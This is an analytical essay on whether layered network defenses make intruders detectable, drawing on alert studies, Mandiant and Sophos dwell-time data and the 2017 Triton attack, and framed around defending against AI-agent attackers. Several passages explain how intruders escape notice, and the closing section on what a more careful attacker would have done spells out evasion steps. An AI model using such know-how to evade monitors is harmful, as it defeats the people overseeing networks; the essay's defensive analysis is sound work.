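# Do layered defenses make network intruders detectable? Evidence from cybersecurity, and how far it applies to AI attackers

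## The claim, and how an intruder comes to be noticed

Layered defense, also called defense in depth, means protecting a computer network with several separate measures, so that an intruder who gets past one still meets others. A company might put a firewall at the border of its network, require a second proof of identity at login, separate its accounting servers from its office computers, and run monitoring software on all of them. Some of these measures harden the network, which means they remove weaknesses and restrict access to make it more difficult to break into. Security staff also expect the layers to make a break-in easier to see. This matters more now that people attack with AI agents, because a defender who cannot be sure of keeping a very capable attacker out may still hope to catch it inside. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with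 little or no human direction.

The case for using layered defenses to detect intruders is that each layer requires more actions from the intruder, and each action risks leaving a trace. The chance of escaping notice therefore shrinks with each layer, even if no single layer is good at catching anyone. Bejtlich (2009) made an early version of this argument in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs only one exploitable machine to compromise an enterprise. Bejtlich answered that the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding, and that discovery becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads to more machines.

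Bejtlich cautioned that detection depends on how much the security team can see, and that the team often does not own the machines involved. A month later, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on the same blog, TaoSecurity, also conceded that although intruders generally cannot hide "perfectly, continuously, perpetually", they are harder to detect the shorter they stay and the less they steal. The post counts short stays and small thefts as good for the defender, which is fair if the intruder wants years of correspondence, but much less so if the intruder wants a single file of passwords.

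### From a trace to a response

A log is a running record of events on a computer or network, such as logins, program starts and connections. Firewalls and network sensors log traffic. Endpoint detection software records behavior on individual computers and flags or blocks what looks malicious. Larger organizations collect these records in one place and run detection rules over them to produce alerts, which are automatic notices that recorded activity looks suspicious. Recognizing an attack is left to the analysts of a security operations center (SOC), who sort the alerts and investigate some of them. The most common size for a fully staffed center is two to ten people, according to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). The work is slow because the early part of an investigation usually involves matching several logs by hand, as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen,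 Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes.

An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password leaves a record of the account, the time and the network address, all of which may look ordinary. Entry through a software flaw may leave an odd request in a server's log, or nothing. To keep access, the intruder installs a program or creates an account. Endpoint detection can record either, and if the program contacts an outside machine, the firewall can record the connection. The intruder then turns to credential theft, the search for passwords that give access to more systems. Endpoint detection can sometimes flag this as unusual access to the places where a computer stores passwords. Lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine to others, leaves a login on each new machine and a connection between two computers that may never have exchanged data before. The traces of the last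 step depend on the intruder's goal. Copying out a database causes heavy outgoing traffic, but reading one mailbox may add only a few lines to a log that nobody reads.

Between any such action and an effective response lie five steps to detection:

1. The action leaves a trace.
2. Some system records the trace.
3. The record raises an alert.
4. Someone recognizes an attack.
5. Someone acts in time.

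A case can fail at any of them. It can also skip the alert, as when an employee notices strange messages in an outbox and calls the help desk.

In one well-documented case, an intruder set off an alert within two minutes, but no analyst recognized the attack for almost three and a half hours. The case comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which draws on four years of network alerts and the security team's forensic reports from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, the intruder connected to a database server on which one account had no password. The connection raised no alert. At 03:44 the compromised server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which raised the first alert. Another 1,100 alerts came in before an analyst recognized the attack at 07:11 and cut the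 server off. By then the server had tried to guess passwords over 5,164 connections. Yang and colleagues remark that an intruder who had stayed dormant after entering would have been difficult to detect. They also found that the same attacker had scanned the center on five days about a month earlier and raised five alerts, none of them strong enough to draw attention.

Whether three and a half hours is "in time" depends on how fast the intruder moves. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike as finding that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others.

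Security systems also log many attacks without raising an alert. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports on 338 million simulated attacks that the security company Picus ran in its customers' networks in the first half of 2026. The customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks and raised a meaningful alert for 14%. These figures come from a vendor whose customers pay to have their defenses tested, so other networks may well do worse.

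### The arithmetic of many small risks

Suppose that each action carries the same chance *p* of ending in someone noticing, and that the chances are independent, so that missing one action has no bearing on missing the next. The defender misses a single action with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* actions with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each action independently has a 2% chance of being noticed, an intruder who takes 100 actions has an 87% chance of being noticed at least once. The chance is 18% after ten actions and passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. Adding a layer that requires another 50 actions cuts the intruder's chance of escaping notice to about a third of what it was. The claim is most attractive in this form, because a defender can miss 98% of actions and still catch most intruders.

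The assumption of independence is weak, because one cause often hides many actions at once. A machine that keeps no logs hides everything the intruder does on it. An intruder with an administrator's password may still look like the administrator after a hundred actions. Staffing matters too. Yang and colleagues found that the team at the Illinois center discovered the fewest attacks on Sundays and the most on Mondays.

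Such shared blind spots can greatly reduce detection even when the average risk per action stays the same. Suppose half of all intruders run a 4% risk of detection per action and the other half, working entirely inside a blind spot, run none. The average is still 2%. Over 100 actions, the defender catches 98% of the first group and nobody in the second, or 49% overall, compared with 87% if every intruder ran a 2% risk. Over 1,000 actions, the overall figure rises to about 50%, its maximum. A new layer helps against the second group only if it covers some of their blind spot.

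Some evidence suggests that real networks look more like this. Underhill reports that in the Picus tests, defenses stopped one conspicuous form of lateral movement about 90% of the time, but stopped quiet exploration and data collection only about 10% of the time. These figures measure blocking rather than noticing, though a tool often has to recognize an action to block it. Intruders also have some choice about which kind of action to take. Many live off the land, meaning they attack with legitimate tools and accounts already in the network instead of malicious software. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that these attacks cause problems for tools that rank alerts by how statistically unusual the activity is, because administrators use the same commands every day.

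Dependence between actions can also help the defender. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. None of these deserves an investigation alone, but together, on one machine within a day, they suggest an infection. The researchers turned this and four similar ideas into scoring rules and tested them on eight sets of alerts. They measured, in effect, the probability that a real attack alert ranks above a false one, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random. Ranking by the severity label that comes with each alert scored 0.72 on average, and the combined rules scored 0.92. This is good evidence for the claim, since the rules rely on an attack in many steps setting off several different alarms, although ranking can't help with an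 intruder who sets off none. Seven of the eight sets come from test networks, however, and the eighth, from a company, contained only a simulated attack.

### Twenty records in a million

So far *p* has stood for the whole chain up to someone noticing. The hardest step to improve is getting from an alert to someone recognizing an intrusion, and Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains why. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, making 20 malicious records. A detector that flagged 90% of malicious records and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real.

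A more sensitive detector barely changes this, because one that caught all 20 malicious records would still raise 1,000 false alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave 28 alerts, 18 of them real. This is why Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

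A defender can raise the chance that each of an intruder's actions triggers an alert by writing broader detection rules. But because intrusions are rare, most of the extra alerts are likely to be false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules, found that general ones significantly increase analysts' workload. Beyond some point, more alerts may make analysts less likely to recognize an intruder.

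Measured alert volumes support Axelsson's argument. The Illinois center's network monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day in the period to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, by which time the center had improved its rules and begun to block some attackers automatically. A team of nine still had nearly 14,000 alerts a day to deal with. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause. About 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as the center's own security scans. Another 27% came from failed attacks. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%.

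Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks. The database intrusion produced 1,101 of them, and an attack that misused an open port produced 12. An insider who mined cryptocurrency on the center's machines produced only one, on a day with 24,921 alerts. The team caught the insider too, using a rule it had written after missing a similar case. So a single alert can be enough if somebody has foreseen the behavior. But the number of alerts per attack varied a thousandfold, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per action.

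It is unclear how typical this center is, because its network is unusually open and surveys elsewhere report very different alert volumes. The Ponemon Institute found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which analysts investigate 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a median of roughly 100 a day and a mean near 1,000. A vendor of AI tools backed each survey, and organizations may not count the same things as alerts. Uetz and colleagues report that just six rules in one of the company's several monitoring tools raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

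If, on the pessimistic figures, 14% of actions raise an alert and analysts look into 37% of alerts, then analysts see about 5% of actions. Over 50 actions, the formula gives a 93% chance that they see at least one. Low rates alone therefore cannot explain an intruder who works in a network for months unseen. The misses must cluster, and alert overload is one cause, because analysts skip the kinds of alerts that have always turned out harmless. Analysts can also look into an alert and fail to recognize the attack. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts an earlier experiment in which people trained on alarms that were 52% real later caught more attacks, and raised fewer false alarms, than people trained on alarms that were 12% real. Both shares are far higher than any in the Illinois data.

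Software that reads every alert might break this pattern. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which belonged to the attack. Agents organized in five common ways missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Agents often closed an alert because they had searched for related activity and found no records. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

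That is a large improvement, but the base rate matters here too. Attack alerts made up 18% of the test set, compared with 0.01% in Illinois. The better system wrongly passed on about 1% of the harmless alerts, which would mean well over a hundred false alarms a day at the Illinois volume. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test set also came from noisy scanning of web servers. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and heard that their concern was shifting from false alarms toward attacks that people miss because they rely too much on AI.

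### The intrusions nobody found

Nearly everything known about real intrusions comes from intrusions that somebody eventually found. The team at the Illinois center detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they began, but that is a share of the attacks in the center's files, which leave out any attack nobody noticed. This makes the figure weaker support for the claim than it first appears. Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the later alerts, and they allow that missed attacks may be among them. Even among the known cases, the network monitor raised no related alert in 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The intruders in those four had mostly used valid accounts and taken or sent little, and the center learned of the attacks from account owners and from other people or tools.

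Intrusion records leave out intruders who were never detected, which can bias them severely. If 60 of 100 intruders are noisy and quickly caught, and 40 are quiet and never caught, the records will include only the 60 noisy ones. The same problem affects dwell time, the number of days between entry and detection, because an intrusion that is still undetected has no dwell time to report. Famous cases are biased the other way, because investigators and journalists write most about intruders who stayed hidden for a long time. Exercises in which the attackers work for the defender and keep their own notes avoid much of this bias, but they are not real attacks.

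The strongest support for the claim would come from cases in which intruders got past several protections and a later, separate one detected them before they reached their goal. It would also help the claim if intruders who take more actions get caught sooner, or if they give up things they want in order to avoid detection. Cases in which intruders take hundreds of actions across many machines for months and nobody notices would be evidence against it, especially if the traces were in the logs the whole time. If the victim learns of the intrusion from an outsider, that counts against the victim's own layers, though it may count in favor of someone else's.

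Some outcomes are easy to misread. Noticing an intruder a week after the theft fits the arithmetic of layered detection but does the owner little good. An intruder whom the defender expels on the first day may try again. When criminals encrypt a company's files and leave a ransom note, the company learns of the intrusion from the criminals, not from any layer of its defenses.

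## How long intruders go unnoticed: Mandiant's records, 2011 to 2025

If better layers of defense make intruders easier to notice, victims should be finding them sooner. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the victims and has published statistics on them since 2010 in a yearly report, M-Trends. The best-known figure is the global median dwell time. Half of the intruders in a year's cases went undetected for longer than that.

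Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. For each attack, investigators look for the first evidence of malicious activity and count the days until somebody detected the intrusion. The sample includes only organizations that learned of a break-in and brought in Mandiant, so it leaves out victims who never noticed an intruder, dealt with one alone or hired a competitor. High-tech companies made up 17% of the sample and financial companies 14.6%. Mandiant's percentages fit a total of about 412 cases, or a multiple of that. If the lower total is right, 54 cases involved ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them.

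The date an intrusion began is less certain than the date it was discovered. If the logs from the first months are gone, the earliest surviving evidence may be from long after the intruder got in, making the intrusion look shorter than it was. Jurgen Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, warns in a post announcing the *M-Trends 2026* report that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves organizations unable to tell how a long-staying intruder got in.

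### From 416 days to 14

The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015 and 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The table gives Mandiant's figures for selected years, with the medians in days.

| Year | All cases | Found by the victim | Reported from outside | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
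| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Reports from outside the victim organization include those from the attackers themselves. The 2021 median covers the 15 months from October 2020 to December 2021 (Google Cloud, 2022). Mandiant (2025) called the rise in 2024 the first since the reports began, but the median had also risen from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017.

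In 2025, 52% of victims found the intrusion themselves, 34% heard of it from an outside party, such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard of it from the attacker, typically through a ransom note. The median time before discovery was 9 days when the victim found the intruder, 26 when an outside party did, and 7 when the attacker made contact. The 25-day figure in the table combines the last two groups. The 52% overstates how often technical layers detect intruders, because Mandiant also counts a report from an observant employee as internal detection.

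Victims in one region can discover a larger share of their intrusions themselves than victims in another, yet take longer to do so. In 2025, victims in Europe, the Middle East and Africa discovered 60% of their intrusions themselves, compared with 50% in the Americas. But the intruders in those cases had gone unnoticed for a median of 19 days, compared with 9 days in the Americas.

Spies and North Korean IT workers went unnoticed far longer than other intruders, with a median of 122 days for each group. The IT workers take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government, and several went unnoticed for more than a year. They are a hard case for layered defense because the employer itself gives them an account.

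### Better defenses or different intruders?

Mandiant's staff have often read the falling median as progress. Steven Stone, then a vice president of the firm, called the drop from 24 days to 21 a "demonstrable" advance (Hurley, 2022). Mandiant linked the next drop, to 16 days, to partnerships and information sharing between organizations (Reed, 2023). In *M-Trends 2024*, Kutscher (2024) called 2023's median of 10 days a big win for defenders, but acknowledged that ransomware helps push the figure down.

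Most ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. In 2025 the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases, after a median of five days. Those five days mostly reflect how long the criminals needed to complete the attack, and would be just as short in a network that nobody was watching. If ransomware cases become more common, the overall median can fall without anyone getting better at detection.

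Suppose an investigator handles nine cases in a year. Seven are espionage, with dwell times of 40, 90, 120, 150, 200, 300 and 400 days, and two are ransomware, with dwell times of 4 and 6 days. The median is the fifth value in order, 120 days. The next year, the investigator handles seven espionage cases with the same dwell times as before, and eight ransomware cases in which the attackers announce themselves after 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 days. The median is now the eighth of 15 values, 10 days. It has fallen by more than 90%, even though the spies went unnoticed for just as long.

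A change in the mix of cases could have such a large effect only if quick cases became the majority, but ransomware accounted for just 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from a ransomware gang made up about 6%. Among the cases without ransomware, 40.5% were discovered within a week and another 18.7% within 30 days, so their median must lie between 8 and 30 days. Extortion cases of all kinds, including those in which criminals stole data and threatened to publish it without using ransomware, made up 23% of investigations. Even if all of them had lasted less than a month, removing them would leave a median of about 30 days, far below the 101 days of 2017.

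Criminal cases also did not keep growing as a share of the sample. Between 2020 and 2025, attackers tried to make money in 26% to 38% of each year's investigations, while the median time intruders went unnoticed fell from 24 days to 10 and then rose to 14. An increase in ransomware therefore cannot explain much of the fall after 2020. It may explain more of the steeper fall from 101 days in 2017 to 24 in 2020, but Mandiant's breakdown of motives starts too late to show whether it does.

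The cases that victims found themselves also suggest a real improvement. Their median time to detection fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 9 in 2025. Ransom notes cannot have directly caused this drop, because Mandiant counts them as reports from outside, and only about a tenth of the internally detected cases in 2025 involved ransomware. But the intruders may have become faster and more careless, which would make them easier to find with the same defenses.

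The longest intrusions also seem to have become somewhat shorter, which a changed mix of cases alone should not cause. In 2018, 32% of intrusions lasted more than six months, compared with about 12% in 2025. Adding quick cases would lower that share by itself, so a fairer comparison includes only intrusions that lasted more than 30 days. Of these, 47% lasted more than six months in 2018 and 30% in 2025. This is modest evidence that defenders now catch slow intruders earlier. But North Korean IT workers, half of whom were caught within about four months, and missing logs may each account for some of the change.

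The share of intrusions that victims found themselves suggests less improvement in their defenses than the median does. It rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017, and has fluctuated since then without passing that level. However, quicker detection by outsiders has held the share down. The median for intrusions reported by outsiders fell from 186 days in 2017 to 13 in 2023. Some of that fall must be due to ransom notes, but some is probably due to police and security companies noticing an attacker at one victim and warning the others.

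The fall in how long intruders go unnoticed looks partly real. Ransomware contributed, but it makes up too few of the recent cases to explain a median of two weeks. Mandiant's series doesn't show whether spies in particular have become easier to find. Their median in 2025 was 122 days, longer than the median for all intruders in 2016 or 2017.

### Reading the rise in 2025

Mandiant attributes the increase in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to a change in the mix of cases, with more long-term espionage and more North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% a year earlier, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Changes in the mix can also lower the median, so they may explain part of the earlier declines. Attackers may also have become better at evading defenses, which is the reason Kutscher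 gives for the increase in the announcement.

A three-day change is small enough that chance alone could explain it. With about 400 investigations, a median of 14 days could shift by several days even if the cases were a random sample of intrusions, which they are not.

The figures for reports from outside show why one year's change should be read with caution. Their median more than doubled, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025. These reports include both notices from outside parties and attackers' own announcements. For outside parties, the median was 26 days in 2024 (Kutscher 2025, *M-Trends 2025*) and the same in 2025. For attackers' announcements, which made up 14% of all cases in both years, it rose from 5 days to 7. When a sample mixes very short and very long cases, few may lie near the middle, and a small shift at either end can then move the median a long way.

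### A second set of cases

The security company Sophos reports much shorter dwell times than Mandiant. Its *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, with a median of three days. In 84% of them, the victim had fewer than 1,000 employees. In both companies' cases, defenders now detect the typical known intrusion within days or weeks, and ransomware does not fully explain the short dwell times. Among the Sophos cases in which a victim called for help after an attack, the median was five days overall and six without ransomware.

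Sophos's figures show how a change in the mix of cases can affect the median time that intruders go unnoticed. The median fell from four days to two in 2024, largely because the company had added cases from customers whose networks it already monitored, as Sophos (2025) acknowledged. In the following report, the overall median rose to three days, although the median for victims who called for help had fallen by 29%. Neither change in the overall median reflects what happened to those victims.

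Comparing Sophos's two kinds of customers comes closer to testing a layer of defense. Intruders went undetected for a median of two days in networks Sophos monitored, compared with five days in those of victims who called for help. Constant monitoring very likely explains some of the difference. But a monitoring team also handles small incidents, which tend to be short and would never lead anyone to hire an investigator. Organizations that pay for monitoring may also take better care of their networks in other ways. And Sophos sells the monitoring service, so it has an interest in the result. A fair test would assign monitoring to networks at random, whereas these organizations chose whether to buy it.

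### A short stay can still be a failure

Attackers can steal data before anyone detects them even when dwell time is short. In the Sophos cases, stolen data typically left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected the attack. Sophos attributes short dwell times to both faster attackers and better defenders. These causes are hard to separate, because the median falls when defenders detect intruders sooner and also when attackers finish sooner and trigger an alert as they leave.

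The Mandiant teams that break into clients' networks to test them needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to Kutscher's 2024 post. At that pace, even the record-low median dwell time of 10 days left most intruders enough time. In 2025, defenders or outsiders detected 41.5% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated within a week, but some of those were ransomware cases in which the damage was already done. A victim who finds a spy after 60 days, but before the spy reaches anything valuable, has done better than many of these victims, though dwell time alone would rank that victim as slower.

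Better detection can raise the median by uncovering long-running intrusions, so a region with a low median may simply be failing to find them. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017. Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, said that organizations there had uncovered more old intrusions, some active for several hundred days. He welcomed the discoveries but noted that they made the statistic worse (Bisson, 2018).

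### Too many short stays and too many long ones

The spread of dwell times is more useful than the median for judging the case for layered defense. If every intruder ran the same risk of detection each day, a median of 14 days would correspond to a risk of about 5% a day, and fewer than one intrusion in 5,000 would last longer than six months. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 11.6% did, which would be 48 out of 412. Very short stays were also more common than equal risks would produce, with 41.5% ending within a week compared with an expected 29%.

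The daily risk of detection must therefore differ greatly from case to case. A median of 122 days corresponds to a daily risk of about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the figure for all intruders, and it covers only spies who were eventually caught. According to Mandiant, the groups that stay longest use tools already on the victim's systems, keep custom malware to a minimum and delete their traces. Some work from edge devices, the firewalls and similar appliances at a network's border, which often cannot run endpoint detection. Victims differ too, since some keep better logs and have more people to read them, so dwell times cannot show how much of a long stay is due to the intruder's skill and how much to the network's weakness.

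Either way, the long stays do not fit the earlier example of an independent 2% risk per action. At that risk, an intruder taking just one action a day would have a 91% chance of being noticed within four months. Half of the spies in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for longer than that. Either they did very little, or most of their actions fell into the same blind spots.

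## Triton, 2017: a safety system that shut the plant down and exposed the intruders

The spies in Mandiant's cases mostly had to avoid software that watches computers. An intruder who wants to damage a factory or refinery must also interfere with machinery, which has its own protections. In August 2017, one of these protections exposed intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant after the plant's firewalls, antivirus software and staff had failed to stop them. The intruders' malware is best known as Triton, though some analysts call it Trisis or HatMan.

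### A controller that stops the plant

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as refining oil. Most of it keeps the process going, but a safety system is a separate controller that shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous, for example by cutting off the inflow or heating of a gas when the temperature or pressure gets too high. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, safety systems work independently of the normal controls. They also act without waiting for an operator.

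An attacker who wants to cause an explosion therefore has to disable the safety system, or change the limits at which it reacts, before misusing the normal controls. Otherwise, if the attacker raises the pressure in a vessel, the safety system should stop the process before the vessel bursts. Tampering with the safety system alone does no damage, because it does not control the process, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security pointed out in an alert (2017). CISA's *HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US government's cybersecurity agency, concluded that an attacker who degraded both systems at once could harm people or the environment unless further safety mechanisms prevented it. Many plants have mechanical safeguards of this kind.

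All this requires detailed knowledge of the particular plant. Dragos thought an attacker probably could not learn enough by spying on the network alone.

Michael Assante, writing for the security training institute SANS, argued that an attacker who only wanted to stop production would have gone after the normal controls, which are easier to reach. He inferred that the makers of Triton wanted to prevent a safe shutdown, and that they had or planned a second tool to make the process dangerous. CISA also considered such a tool very likely, but none had been found by the time of its 2019 analysis.

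### June: an equipment fault

E&E News, which published the fullest account of the case in 2019, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. It is unclear how long the intruders had been there. A US indictment dates their entry to May 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, dated it to 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Investigators also found unrelated malware that had been in the plant for years, which probably made the entry harder to date. The intruders went undiscovered for two to three months if the indictment is right, somewhat less than the median of 101 days in Mandiant's cases for 2017, or for about three years if Lee is right.

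The intruders crossed from the plant's office network to its operational technology through a badly configured zone between the two, although the network's design had looked secure. They used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation, a computer that engineers use to program the safety controllers.

The intruders left traces on the way. The plant's antivirus software flagged a tool for stealing credentials, and remote sessions ran from the office network to engineering workstations, which were supposed to be isolated from it. At least one trace therefore produced an alert, the third of the five steps to detection, but nobody recognized the attack.

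On a Saturday evening in June, the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one safety controller, according to the indictment. Within minutes the safety system started an emergency shutdown. Few engineers were at work, and everything else in the plant seemed normal.

The controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the components, found no fault and returned them to the plant. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who investigated the later shutdown, said the June inquiry had covered mechanics and engineering but not security. The plant attributed the outage to a malfunction and resumed production after about a week.

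Schneider disputes that it missed an attack. The company told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the main processors and shipped them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting the power had cleared their memory. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests on site. CISA's analysis supports the point about memory, since a full reset removes Triton's changes to a controller. Unplugging a controller that seemed faulty could therefore destroy the best evidence of the attack. But it would not have erased the traces on the engineering workstation or in the network, and Gutmanis complained that nobody looked there.

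The engineers' assumption was reasonable, because equipment fails often and no publicly known attack had ever targeted a safety system of this kind. Axelsson's base-rate problem applies here too, even though safety systems raise very few alarms. A broken controller is the most likely explanation for any single shutdown, so engineers who assume one will miss the rare attack. The division of labor made an attack even harder to recognize, because the engineering department is usually responsible for safety controllers, and security staff may never hear of a fault in one.

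The intruders seem to have learned more from the June shutdown than the plant's staff did. They could tell that their malware had failed, and over the next two months they ran their programs repeatedly, collected more credentials and prepared a version of the malware for the plant's exact model of controller.

### August: six controllers

On August 4, at 7:43 p.m., two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the malware had reached six controllers.

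A single controller failure could be an accident, but when several controllers fail on the same evening for no visible reason, they probably share a cause, such as their power supply, their software or an intruder. According to Schneider, the plant's staff suspected a security incident this time, and a Schneider engineer responded within four hours of the request for help.

Engineers then searched more widely than in June and found unusual communication between the office network and the workstations. The plant called in a team, including Gutmanis, from its part-owner, the oil company Saudi Aramco. At first the team could not rule out that an employee was responsible. Then Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. He told CyberScoop and a conference audience that the intruders had been in the network so long that they had grown complacent and left their tools behind.

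The safety system gave people a reason to investigate, and they recognized the attack from evidence on ordinary computers. Some of that evidence predated the June shutdown, so better network monitoring could have exposed the intruders without the safety system. But nobody had investigated the alerts that the network's own defenses did raise, whereas the plant had to find out why it had lost a week of production for the second time that summer.

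### Good design or bad malware?

Each controller at Petro Rabigh had three main processors running the same program. Dragos explains that the processors vote in every cycle on what the controller should do. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service, so that a single faulty processor cannot cause a wrong decision. The controller also compares the code on the processors. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports that FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, found this comparison had failed after the intruders changed the code. The controllers then failed safe, stopping the process because they could no longer be relied on to protect it.

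Engineers build in such checks mainly to catch hardware faults, such as a bit of memory that flips by accident. A mismatch stops the plant whatever its cause, so the check can also catch tampering, but only if the tampering produces a mismatch.

Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, told Automation World that the system had responded appropriately and put itself into a safe state. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), he said that the equipment had picked up a mistake in the malware. Both descriptions of the shutdown can be true, though a manufacturer has reason to prefer the first. The second is more useful for judging what would happen in another attack.

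The mistake seems to have been avoidable. CISA tested a version of the malware with its known bugs fixed and ran its own code on a controller. Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano (2018), of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, report in *TRITON* that they also got a malicious program to work on the same type of controller. These results suggest that the comparison stops a faulty change to the code but can miss a well-made one. Kling said the malware would likely have gone unnoticed if the plant had not shut down.

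A much simpler protection, the physical key switch on each controller, could have blocked the change altogether. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controller does not accept new programs. At Petro Rabigh, someone had left the switch on several controllers in the "program" position, and the intruders could overwrite only those. In its instructions, Schneider advises plants to remove the key and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the wrong position.

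Keeping the controllers' key switch out of program mode would have been safer but might have made the intruders harder to detect. They would have failed to change the controllers, the plant would have kept running, and nobody would have searched the workstations. Hardening can block an intruder at one point without revealing the intrusion.

How close the plant came to disaster depends on what the intruders wanted, which is less certain than many accounts imply. FireEye had moderate confidence that they shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. Its main reason, quoted by TechTarget, was that the intruders could have stopped the plant with a simple command but instead tried several times to install working code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a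 Russian military research institute and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested these allegations. E&E News reported in 2019 that the ultimate goal was still unknown.

If the intruders wanted to cause an explosion, the defenders acted in time, though probably with some luck. The intruders had not finished the part of the attack aimed at the safety system, and investigators never published evidence of the other part. If the intruders wanted lasting access for a future conflict, they had already had it for months.

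### What a more careful attacker would have done

The intruders appear to have tested their malware on a working refinery. A more careful attacker would have tested it on a controller of the same model first. Di Pinto and colleagues, who bought used parts online, put the cost of one at $5,000 to $10,000, which a government could easily afford. Some of the malware's files carry time stamps from August 3 and the morning of August 4, the day of the shutdown. Time stamps are weak evidence, but these would fit intruders who were still preparing their tools hours before they used them.

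The makers of Triton may well have owned a test controller and still been surprised, because every plant sets up its safety system differently. But a test bench with the right processors would at least have shown whether they accepted the changed code. The processors' response to that code exposed the intruders, so the step that led to their discovery was among the easiest to rehearse.

An attacker cannot learn from a controller on a bench how a furnace will behave when the pressure rises and the safety system stays idle, or which relief valve will open first. For that, the attacker needs a copy of the plant, a very good simulation, or repeated trials on the real plant. Each trial on the real plant risks causing another unexplained event that someone may investigate.

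A careful attacker would also have given the plant fewer reasons to investigate. If the intruders had tampered with one controller in August instead of six, an equipment fault would have remained a plausible explanation. Gutmanis's team would have found less if the intruders had deleted their tools from the workstation after each use. None of this requires unusual skill. Triton is therefore weaker evidence for layered defense than the outcome suggests, because the intruders caught by this late layer had made several avoidable mistakes.

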